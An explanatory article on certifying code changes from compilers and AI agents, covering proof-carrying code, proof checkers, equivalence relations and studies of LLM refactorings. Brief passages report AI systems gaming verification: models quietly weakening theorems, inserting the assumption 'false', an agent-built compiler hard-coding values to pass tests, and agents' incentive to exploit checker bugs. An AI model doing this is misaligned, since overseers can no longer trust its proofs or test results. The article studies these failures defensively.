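# Certifying Machine-Made Code Changes with Proof-Carrying Code, Translation Validation and Equality Saturation

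## What a certified code change is

A certified code change is a change to a program that comes with evidence a machine can check. A program called the *rewriter* proposes the new code and supplies a *certificate*, such as a formal proof that the new code never reads memory it isn't allowed to read, or that it returns the same results as the old code. The rewriter can be almost any program, including a compiler pass, a search program, a language model or an agent that edits a codebase. A second program, the *checker*, reads the code and the certificate and accepts or rejects the change. Nobody has to trust the rewriter, because if it has a bug or has been tampered with, the worst that should happen is that the checker rejects the change.

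The idea goes back to *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which proposed a way for an operating system to run small pieces of machine code from ordinary users inside its kernel, the privileged core where a stray write can crash the whole machine. The system's designer publishes a safety policy, a set of rules about what such code may touch. The user proves that the code obeys the policy and ships the proof with the code. In experiments with network packet filters, the kernel checked each proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and could then run the code with no further precautions.

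The usual alternative is a cryptographic signature, which establishes who produced the code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this weak because it depends on "personal authority". Trusted people, and the compilers they write, make mistakes and can even act maliciously. A proof can be checked without trusting its author, so it makes no difference whether a careful engineer, a language model or an attacker wrote it. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check nearly always fails, and if it succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy.

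### A proof two steps long

Say a program contains a branch that runs only when a complicated condition holds, and a rewriter wants to delete the branch because the condition can never hold. The condition involves two true-or-false values, x and y, and requires all four of these lines at once:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Deleting the branch is harmless if no choice of x and y satisfies all four. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses these same lines to explain a proof format called LRAT, in which every step adds a line and lists the earlier lines that justify it. The certificate for the deletion has two steps:

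5. x (from lines 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from lines 5, 3 and 4)

To test step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, but line 2 requires x to be true or y to be false. This contradiction means x must be true, so the checker adds line 5 to the list. Step 6 requires no assumption. Line 5 makes x true, line 3 then forces y to be true, and this violates line 4. No values of x and y satisfy all the lines, so the branch is dead code and the checker accepts the deletion.

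Suppose the rewriter wrongly cites lines 1 and 3 in step 5. With x false, line 1 forces y to be true and line 3 holds, so the checker finds no contradiction and rejects the step. In fact x follows from the other lines, but the checker doesn't search for another justification. Rejecting a good change loses an improvement, whereas accepting a bad one defeats the checker's only purpose, so Philipp doesn't try to make the checkers accept every correct certificate.

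This is also why checking a proof is easier than finding one. Two variables have only four combinations, but n variables have 2ⁿ, and whoever produces the proof has to search for one that covers them all. The checker only follows the references it is given. Its work grows with the length of the proof, which can be very long, so checking can still take a long time. Because the checker does no searching, it can be small enough for a person to read.

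### From code to formulas

Proving anything about code first requires a formal meaning for the programming language, that is, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, wrote one for a large part of the instruction set of the Sparc processor. They describe the state of the machine by its registers r and its memory m. The instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the sum in register 1 takes the state (r, m) to a new state (r′, m′) such that

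r′(1) = r(2) + r(3), r′(x) = r(x) for every x other than 1, and m′ = m.

Without the last two conditions, the definition would allow an addition to change the rest of the machine's state arbitrarily.

Whether a code change is correct can depend on how the processor does arithmetic. A rewriter might simplify the test "x + 1 > x" to "true", which is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But on the processor that Necula and Lee modelled, addition wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so when x is 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 0, and the original test is false while the new one is true.

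Once the meaning is fixed, a question about code becomes a logical formula. Two versions of that test differ if some x makes the formula "the old result differs from the new result" true. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that automatically checks whether formulas about numbers, bits and arrays can be made true. It treats each comparison as true or false, searches for a consistent assignment, and adds arithmetic facts as it goes, such as that x > 0 and x < 0 can't both hold. If it returns "satisfiable", it can also give the values. Here it would give x = 2⁶⁴ − 1, and anyone can check that the two versions disagree on that value.

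An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no input separates the two versions. This is the desired result, but it comes with no example input that could be used to check it. Philipp found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that report "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have solutions. The remedy is to have the solver write out a proof like the one above, with extra kinds of steps for arithmetic and other reasoning. Philipp extended z3 to do that, and separate checkers accepted its proofs for all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 packages of Rust code.

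Solvers struggle with statements about loops that run any number of times, or lists of any length. For those, people use a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle to write a statement and build a proof of it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". A small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) does the checking, using a few rules of logic. One rule is that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. Appel and colleagues use this rule twice to show that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Large proofs consist of very many steps of about that size.

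The kernel checks proof steps the same way whether they come from a human, an automatic tactic or an AI (MIT lecture notes, 2026). For a long time, finding those steps took a prohibitive amount of work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had proved correct by 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify 8,700 lines of C. Language models have reduced that work. The blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours, whereas a comparable proof had taken its human author several months.

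Checking a proof usually takes far less work than writing it. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines from over 700 contributors, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker takes about 100 seconds to process all of it. The gap narrows when machines write very large proofs. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician who tried to compile them ran out of memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

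### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that has to be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it says. Appel and colleagues kept theirs under 2,700 lines, while Java virtual machines of the time, which also had to decide whether to run strangers' code, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Of the lines in Appel's system, 1,865 defined the logic, the arithmetic, the processor and the notion of safety, and more than half of these lines described what machine instructions do. These definitions have to be correct too because, as Appel and colleagues write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem."

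It is easy to state the wrong theorem. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It compiles and looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. That mistake is fairly harmless because a false statement can't be proved, but a statement that is too weak does more damage because it can be. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

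Checkers have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel, which let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug in nanoda.

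Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took the episode as an argument against storing proofs. In Isabelle's tradition, the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the kernel checks each step as it happens and can then discard it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases in his postmortem. An AI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. People had gone looking for these bugs, so Paulson's point may still hold for errors that arise in ordinary use. The dispute matters less for code changes than it seems to, because someone who receives a change from an untrusted rewriter can check either a stored proof or a script that rebuilds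 it.

Philipp thinks that an agent rewarded for passing a checker has every reason to look for bugs in it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, reports not yet having seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The cheating on record is much cruder. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert the assumption "false", from which any claim follows. A recipient can catch this by listing a proof's assumptions, and should do so before worrying about obscure kernel bugs.

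Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. Because the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code might still have bugs, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust. Breitner then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version refines the original's checking algorithm, meaning it does only what that algorithm allows, so the translation is itself a certified code change.

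### Three things a certificate can show

If a rewriter proposes a faster version of a function that sorts a list of numbers, a certificate might show that the new version obeys a fixed safety policy, such as accessing no memory outside the list. That is useful, but a function that does nothing would also satisfy the policy.

A certificate might instead show that the new function behaves like the old one. Nobody then has to define sorting, because the old code serves as the definition, including its mistakes. If the old function drops duplicates, a faithful replacement drops them too. "Behaves like" has several exact meanings, from agreement on every input to agreement only on inputs that the old code handled properly. The proof about the Rust translation of con-leche is of this kind.

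The certificate might instead show that the function meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what it should do, written separately from the code. For a sorting function, the specification could require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

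Which kind of certificate a change needs depends mostly on whether the change is supposed to alter behavior. A speed-up should preserve behavior, so the old code can serve as the standard. For a bug fix or a new feature, comparison with the old code would flag the intended difference as an error. These changes need a separate specification of the desired behavior, and that specification can be incomplete. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that, for any file under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed file returns the original. A pair of functions that merely copied the data would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller.

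De Moura also suggests a shortcut that combines the two kinds of standard, which is to write a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and have the AI prove that its fast version is equivalent.

### Why no method handles every program

Certificates are useful because no tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Given any program P, we can build two functions. One runs P, discards its output and returns 0. The other returns 0 immediately. They behave the same exactly when P stops, because otherwise the first function never returns. A tool that could compare every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

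Practical methods avoid this problem in different ways. Some restrict the programs: Necula and Lee's packet filters contained no loops, and their proofs were generated fully automatically. Others require extra information from the rewriter. Necula's system for code with loops needs an invariant for each loop, a fact that holds on every iteration. A tool can also stop and answer "unknown", in which case the cautious course is to keep the old code. The rewriter's task is easier than judging arbitrary pairs of programs, because it only has to justify the changes it chooses to make and can avoid those it can't justify.

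### Who needs this

Compilers are the oldest case. They transform every program they handle, usually in many passes, and hardly anyone reads what comes out.

Coding agents have made the need for certification more pressing, because they produce code faster than people can review it, and tests are a weak check on a system that optimizes for passing them. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents built in two weeks. It hard-codes values to pass its tests.

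Program-search systems search for programs that solve a collection of tasks, then move the fragments that recur in them into a shared library. Each such refactor affects every program that uses the library, so a bad rewrite can break working solutions. If the system also rewrites itself, as a Gödel machine would (a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving the change worthwhile), each accepted change helps produce later ones, so an early mistake can carry into later versions.

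## Deciding whether a change keeps, narrows or alters behavior

Before a rewriter can produce a certificate, someone has to decide what the change must preserve, because that decision fixes what there is to prove. Take a small Python function that averages a list of numbers:

```
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total = total + x
    return total / len(xs)
```

The Python function `average` divides by zero when given an empty list, which raises an error. Here are three possible edits to it. Edit A moves the loop into a helper function, `add_up`, which `average` then calls. Edit B returns 0 for an empty list. Edit C leaves out outliers, defined as numbers more than ten times the median (the middle value of the sorted list). For [1, 2, 2, 3, 92], the original function returns 20, and the version with edit C returns 2.

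### Four ways for two versions to agree

Let O(x) be the set of outcomes the old version can produce on input x, and N(x) the corresponding set for the new version. An outcome is everything an observer can see, so raising an error or running forever counts as one. Most functions have one outcome per input, but a program whose threads can finish in different orders may have several.

*Full equivalence* means that the versions behave the same on every input, old bugs included:

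N(x) = O(x) for every x.

*Partial equivalence* requires agreement only where the old version stops:

if the old version stops on x, then N(x) = O(x).

A factorial function that counts down to 0 never stops if it starts from −1. A new version that reports an error for negative numbers is partially but not fully equivalent to it.

That formula follows Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*. Much of the literature instead uses a symmetric definition, such as the one in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022), where two functions are partially equivalent if they return the same output for any input on which both stop. Under that definition, a new function that never stops is partially equivalent to everything. *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs* (2020) notes that partial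 equivalence isn't a true equivalence relation, so it fails across a series of changes. Suppose version 1 returns 1, version 2 runs forever and version 3 returns 2. Each version is partially equivalent to the next, yet versions 1 and 3 never agree. One remedy is to prove separately that the two versions stop on exactly the same inputs. *Proving mutual termination*, by Elenbogen, Katz and Strichman, gives rules for such proofs.

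*Refinement* means that the new version does only things that the old version's meaning allowed:

if the old version does nothing undefined on x, then N(x) ⊆ O(x).

"Undefined" refers to cases where the programming language sets no requirements on what a program does. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* why a compiler needs this looser standard. The C language doesn't fix which function runs first in f() + g(). If each function prints a letter, the source program has two possible outcomes, and the compiled program picks one of them, which narrows the behavior without adding anything new. If the old program never does anything undefined and all its outcomes meet some specification, refinement guarantees that all the new program's outcomes meet it too, so the proof doesn't have to be repeated for the new code.

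*Conditional equivalence* requires agreement only where the old version satisfied a stated condition P:

if the old version satisfies P on x, then N(x) = O(x).

Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010), in *Conditional equivalence*, proposed it for bug fixes and new features, where full equivalence is too strict.

Full equivalence implies the other three. The strength of conditional equivalence depends on its condition, P. If P holds on every input, it is full equivalence, and if P is "the old version stops", it is partial equivalence. For programs with one outcome per input, refinement is the case where P is "the old version does nothing undefined". If no input satisfies P, any new program passes, so a reader of the certificate has to read P too.

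Partial equivalence and refinement lie in between, but neither implies the other. Partial equivalence lets the new version return an answer where the old one ran forever, which refinement forbids. Refinement lets the new version do anything where the old one did something undefined, even if the old one stopped.

### Where the three edits fall

| Edit | Relation to the old code | What would certify it |
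|---|---|---|
| A: move the loop into a helper | Full equivalence | A proof that both functions return the same result for every list |
| B: return 0 for an empty list | Conditional equivalence, for nonempty lists | A proof of equality for nonempty lists, plus a one-line specification for the empty list |
| C: ignore outliers | Conditional equivalence, for lists without outliers | A specification of how to treat outliers, plus a proof that the new code meets it |

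Edit A has the simplest certificate. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes a script that certifies rewrites of this kind for Lean functions. The script puts the old and new definitions in one file, adds a theorem that they return the same value for every argument, and has Lean try a fixed series of proof methods. The simplest method, rfl, unfolds the definitions and succeeds if both sides turn into the same expression. Unfolding add_up gives back the original loop, so rfl should be enough for edit A.

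For edit B, the proof about nonempty lists is almost as short, because the new line never runs on them. The empty list is harder, because someone has to decide whether 0 is the right answer. A shopping site that caught the old error and printed "no ratings yet" would now show a product with a rating of 0. More generally, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* that an equivalence check can't settle whether added behavior is desirable. Deciding that takes a task description, tests or a person's judgment.

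The answer for edit B also depends on the language. In C, dividing an integer by zero is undefined, so the same edit to an integer version of the function would be a refinement. Python defines division by zero to raise an error, and callers may rely on that error.

Edit C agrees with the old code on lists without outliers. A proof of that would be useful, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the outlier rule, because it covers only lists from which the rule removes nothing. The rule does contain a mistake. For [−1, −1, −1], ten times the median is −10, and all three numbers are greater than −10, so the function discards the whole list and divides by zero. A specification that required a result for every nonempty list would rule out this behavior.

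### What counts as observable

All four formulas compare outcomes, so their meaning depends on what an outcome includes. Kachroo and colleagues ask people to fix four things before comparing two programs: which inputs count, which visible effects to compare, what to assume about libraries, files and clocks, and how long to wait before calling a run a timeout. If people could choose these afterward, they could explain away any difference.

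Even edit A can change behavior. Suppose the rewriter makes the helper recursive, so that it adds the first number to the sum of the rest. The mathematical result is the same, but by default Python allows only about 1,000 nested calls, so a list of 2,000 numbers now raises an error. The helper also uses more memory if each call copies the rest of the list. A proof about mathematical lists would miss both problems because it doesn't model Python's call limit or memory.

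Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Results can also change if edit A's helper calls Python's built-in sum instead of keeping the loop. Since version 3.12, sum has corrected for rounding errors, so it returns 1.0 for ten copies of 0.1, while the loop gives 0.9999999999999999.

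One can insist on identical results or allow a tolerance. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierRefactor*, a set of tasks that test whether coding agents can speed up code without changing its behavior, accept a new result if it differs from the old one by at most

10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁹ × |old result|.

Tolerances can add up over many edits. If a checker compares each version only with the one before it, a thousand accepted edits could shift a result by about one part in a million. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

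A rewrite can easily duplicate an effect, such as writing to a file, by accident. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when a rewriter replaces a function call with the function's body. If the body uses its parameter twice and the caller passed an expression that reads the next line of a file, the naively rewritten code reads two lines. Such a rewrite can also change when a program releases a lock, which can affect other threads.

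Equivalence proofs usually don't cover running time, though users notice it. Wang and colleagues had six models try to speed up code on 60 tasks, three times each. In 208 of the 1,080 attempts (19.3%), the new code passed every behavior check but ran slower than the old code. One image parser became about thirty times slower. A certificate of full equivalence could still be valid for that parser, so anyone who cares about speed has to measure it separately.

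Finally, callers depend on a function's *signature*, meaning its name, its parameters and the type of its result. Renaming the parameter xs to values leaves every average unchanged, but breaks any caller that writes average(xs=[1, 2]). *SemaDiff* (2026) cites a report that refactorings of public interfaces account for nearly 80% of the changes that break client applications. Wang and colleagues require an agent that rewrites one module to keep the function signatures. An agent that rewrites a whole repository must keep only the command line, the input and output streams and the files, and can redesign everything behind them.

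People can disagree about which differences count as changes in behavior. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on fifty correct refactorings of small Java programs, and the model recognized 48 of them as correct. For the other two, it wrote tests that exposed a difference using reflection, which lets a program inspect its own internals. The benchmark counts these two answers as errors because it excludes internal details from behavior, but the answers would be correct in a codebase that relies on reflection.

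### Refactorings that change behavior

A refactoring changes the structure of code without changing its behavior, but an edit labeled a refactoring may still change it. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Rope, a widely used Python refactoring tool. A class called WordList is a list that converts every string it receives into a Word object. Its append method does the conversion, and its extend method, which adds several items at once, calls append for each item. Inlining extend should replace each call to the method with the method's body and then delete the method. Rope deleted the method but left a call to it in place. Python's ordinary lists also have an extend method, so the remaining call ran that one, which does no conversion. The program still ran without errors, but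 its list now held plain strings.

A language model that read 217 of Rope's edits helped find 13 separate bugs of this kind, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of them. Rope applies fixed, handwritten rules, while language models rewrite code more freely and make more varied mistakes.

The usual defense is to rerun the program's tests, each of which runs the code on one chosen input and checks the result. Tests take little effort, and they run the real code on a real machine, so a test with a long list would catch the recursive helper that a mathematical proof had approved. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

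Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much tests miss. They took 364 Python programs from three collections of programming problems and had six language models rewrite each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. They instructed the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely. For each of the 4,368 rewrites, a fuzzer (a program that generates many inputs) ran the old and new versions on the same inputs, using 2,000 for single functions and 1,000 for complete programs. They classified a rewrite as not equivalent if the fuzzer found even one mismatch.

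After rewrites that timed out or failed to compile were removed (830 in all), 3,538 remained, and 933 of those changed the program's behavior. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Rewrites meant to simplify a program changed its behavior about as often as those meant to speed it up, even though simplifying usually takes shallower edits. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (21.65%) passed the existing tests. A collection with 21 tests per problem missed about the same share of faulty rewrites as one with only 3.

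*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these percentages depend on which rewrites were filtered out. Code that doesn't compile hasn't preserved behavior, and if all 830 removed rewrites were failures, the overall failure rate would be 40% instead of 26%. Some of them, though, may have timed out only because they were run on thousands of inputs. The 202 faulty rewrites that passed the tests, however, are less than 6% of all those analyzed.

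The six models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones still break code. Wang and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 on tasks ranging from an 18-line routine to a 48,000-line repository. Their hidden checks found no change in behavior in 57% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 5, 79% by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 80% by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The models did much better editing code in place (86.5%) than translating it into another language (57%). Many failures were narrow. In one task, a faster version of code for handling network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks and broke a few obscure rules. The tasks are much harder than Dristi and Dwyer's, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how far models have improved. A typical task had only 57 hidden checks, so some of the rewrites that passed probably change behavior in ways a fuzzer would have found.

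Tests also miss differences in behavior between bug fixes. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 fixes written by coding agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects. By running the code, they confirmed that 94 of the fixes (28.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. Some of the 94 may still be correct, since an agent's fix may handle a case that the reference fix ignores.

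### Why matching outputs never prove equality

When a fuzzer finds an input on which two functions give different results, that input proves they differ, just as an example input from an SMT solver does. A long run of matches doesn't prove that they are equivalent. If two functions of a 64-bit number differ on just one value, 2,000 random inputs have a chance of about one in nine quadrillion of including it. Good fuzzers also try suspicious values, such as 0 and the largest possible number, but this doesn't help if the functions differ only on an arbitrary number in the middle.

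Random testing supports a weaker, statistical claim. If two versions differ on 0.15% of the inputs that a fuzzer might draw, the chance that 2,000 independent draws all match is 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 2,000 matches, one can be 95% confident that the versions differ on less than 0.15% of inputs drawn the same way. This bound doesn't cover inputs that the fuzzer never draws. Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzer follows constraints on the inputs for each problem. If a constraint ruled out empty lists, edit B would pass as fully equivalent.

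Fuzzing is still a good first step, because finding a mismatch saves the rewriter from searching for a proof that can't exist. Language models can help sort edits too. In *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026), the best model correctly judged whether two small Python programs were equivalent in 99.69% of 4,500 cases, although many of the changes were crude, such as swapping plus and minus. Another model was right 94.71% of the time but could identify the edit responsible for a difference only 54.44% of the time. A model's verdict can help decide what to prove, but it isn't a certificate, because a checker can't test it.

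The choice gets harder when one change does several things. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of the refactorings by coding agents were in commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages didn't mention refactoring, and that agents often mixed refactorings with bug fixes and new features. Suppose an agent reorganizes twenty functions and fixes a bug in one of them in a single commit. The old and new code aren't fully equivalent, so a mistake in the reorganization can look like part of the fix. If the agent submits the reorganization first, a checker can require full equivalence for all twenty functions, and a person only has to judge the fix.

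## Attaching a safety proof: proof-carrying code

The owner of the machine that runs a program usually has rules that every version must obey, such as staying out of other programs' memory. Proof-carrying code certifies that a program obeys such rules. The checker never compares the new code with the old, so the method works for refactorings, bug fixes and new features.

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the operating system is the *host*, and the user who wants to run code inside it is the *producer*. The host's designer publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns machine code into a logical formula, a set of proof rules, and a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the code. The producer runs the procedure on the code, proves the resulting formula (the *verification condition*) and sends the code and proof together. The host then runs the same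 procedure on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes that formula. The host recomputes the formula because a producer could otherwise prove something harmless and attach the proof to dangerous code.

### From machine code to a formula

Necula and Lee's small example involves a table inside the kernel. Each process has an entry made of two eight-byte words, a tag and a data word, and it may change the data word only if the tag isn't 0. The kernel calls the user's code with the address of the entry in register r0. Write M[a] for the contents of memory at address a, rd(a) for "reading a is safe" and wr(a) for "reading and writing a are both safe". The precondition is

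rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) and (if M[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)),

plus the requirement that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value.

The user's code, written for the DEC Alpha processor, adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. The last column gives the condition that must hold just before each line runs for the rest of the run to be safe.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | Condition for safety from here on |
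|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | r1 = address of the data | rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 − 8) and (if M[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)) |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | r0 = data | rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r1 − 8) and (if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r1)) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | r2 = tag | rd(r1 − 8) and (if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r1)) |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add 1 to the data | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip line 6 if the tag is 0 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
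| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | wr(r1) |
| L1 | RET | return | none |

The procedure fills in that column from the bottom up, with one rule for each kind of instruction. A store to address a requires wr(a). A branch requires the condition of whichever line it goes to, so line 6's condition applies only if r2 isn't 0. A load from a requires rd(a) and replaces the loaded register with M[a] in the condition from the line below, so r2 becomes M[r1 − 8] at line 3. An addition replaces its target register with the sum, so at line 1 every r1 becomes r0 + 8.

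The verification condition is that, for every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies the condition at line 1. To prove it, the producer first shows that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because the processor's addition wraps around at 2⁶⁴, this holds only if r0 is a valid 64-bit value, which is why the precondition includes that requirement. Line 1's condition then reduces to three facts contained in the precondition. If a rewriter deleted the branch at line 5, the condition would require wr(r0 + 8) even when the tag is 0. That doesn't follow from the precondition, so the rewriter couldn't produce a proof.

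Necula and Lee deliberately made the program awkward. It loads the data before testing the tag, reuses r0 for a different value and reads the tag through r1. These are all typical of optimized code. The proof needs only the one extra fact about r0 + 8 − 8.

To show that a proof guarantees safety, Necula and Lee define an idealized Alpha that tests rd or wr before each memory access and gets stuck if the test fails. They prove that a program with a provable verification condition never gets stuck if the host starts it in a state that satisfies the precondition. A real Alpha performs no such tests, but the program runs the same way on both because the tests would always succeed.

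The host checks proofs with a type checker. Necula and Lee write formulas and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a small language in which a formula corresponds to a type and a proof of that formula is an expression of that type. For example, the rule that derives Q from P and "P implies Q" becomes a function that takes a proof of each and returns a proof of Q. Passing it a proof of the wrong formula is a type error, like passing text to a function that expects a number. Their checker was about five pages of C and checked the proof for the kernel-table program in 1.4 milliseconds.

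### The packet filters

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory. It allowed only forward branches, so that a filter always stops. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language.

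| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They compared these filters with three alternatives on a recording of 200,000 packets. The BSD Packet Filter, the usual method at the time, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, and was about ten times slower. The filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code, and were also faster than filters written in the safe language Modula-3. Checking a proof takes time up front, so the TCP filter saved time overall only after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with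 fault isolation. Their network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

The experiment is small, and its slowest competitor was an interpreter, which favors proofs because modern Linux compiles filters to machine code. The proofs were easy to find. Necula and Lee call their theorem prover a toy, and they sometimes had to add a fact about arithmetic to it, but it usually needed only five to ten seconds per filter.

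### Where loop invariants and proofs come from

Working from the bottom up fails when a program jumps backward, because the condition at the top of a loop then depends on itself. The producer therefore has to attach an invariant to each loop. The procedure cuts the program at the invariants and generates a formula for each piece. Together, these formulas require that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass is safe and restores the invariant, and that on exit the invariant guarantees whatever the host requires. The host doesn't need to trust the invariant, because the proof has to establish it.

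Necula and Lee tried this on a loop that computes a checksum for network packets. Their 39-instruction version ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

Invariants are easy to find when the safety policy is type safety. For example, Necula proved the safety of an assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list, for use inside programs written in the language ML. The policy required the routine to respect ML's types, and the loop's invariant is just that one register holds a list and another an integer. In general, such an invariant lists the type of every register whose value the program will still use, and a compiler for a typed language already has that information.

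This makes possible a *certifying compiler*, which outputs a safety proof along with the machine code. The compiler derives the invariants from the source program's types and builds the proof from the same reasoning it used to determine that the code is safe. If it can't prove that an array index is within bounds, it can leave a test in the code. The branch rule then lets the proof assume that the index is within bounds on the path where the test passes. The host doesn't need to trust the compiler either, because if a bug makes the compiler emit unsafe code, that code has no valid safety proof.

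In 1996, Necula and Lee had built only a toy compiler of this kind. Appel and Felty (1999) reported in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* that proof generation was by then fully automatic for simple policies and type-safe source languages.

Properties that types don't capture still need invariants and proofs, and AI agents now do much of the work of finding them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a project in which a person set the goals and reviewed the specifications, while agents wrote all the code and proofs. No human reviewed the agents' work, and the project accepts it only because a proof assistant or a verified checker does.

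### Building the policy from first principles

Necula's policy for ML contains typing rules, for instance that if v is the address of a pair, it is safe to read the word at v and the word after it. The host has to trust these rules, because Necula proved them sound on paper and the host's checker doesn't check that proof. The rules also fix how programs lay out data in memory, so in effect they tie the host to one source language and one compiler.

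Appel and Felty's alternative, *foundational* proof-carrying code, takes the typing rules out of the policy. The policy describes only what the processor's instructions do and which addresses a program may use. Types become definitions that the producer supplies. For example, v is a pair of an A and a B in memory m if

v and v + 1 are readable, m(v) is an A, and m(v + 1) is a B.

The producer then proves Necula's rule about pairs as a lemma from the definition. A producer with a different language can define different types and send code to the same host. Appel and Felty also move the meaning of each instruction out of the procedure that generates formulas and into the logic, so the host no longer has to trust that procedure. Appel and colleagues later wrote a small checker that builds on this approach.

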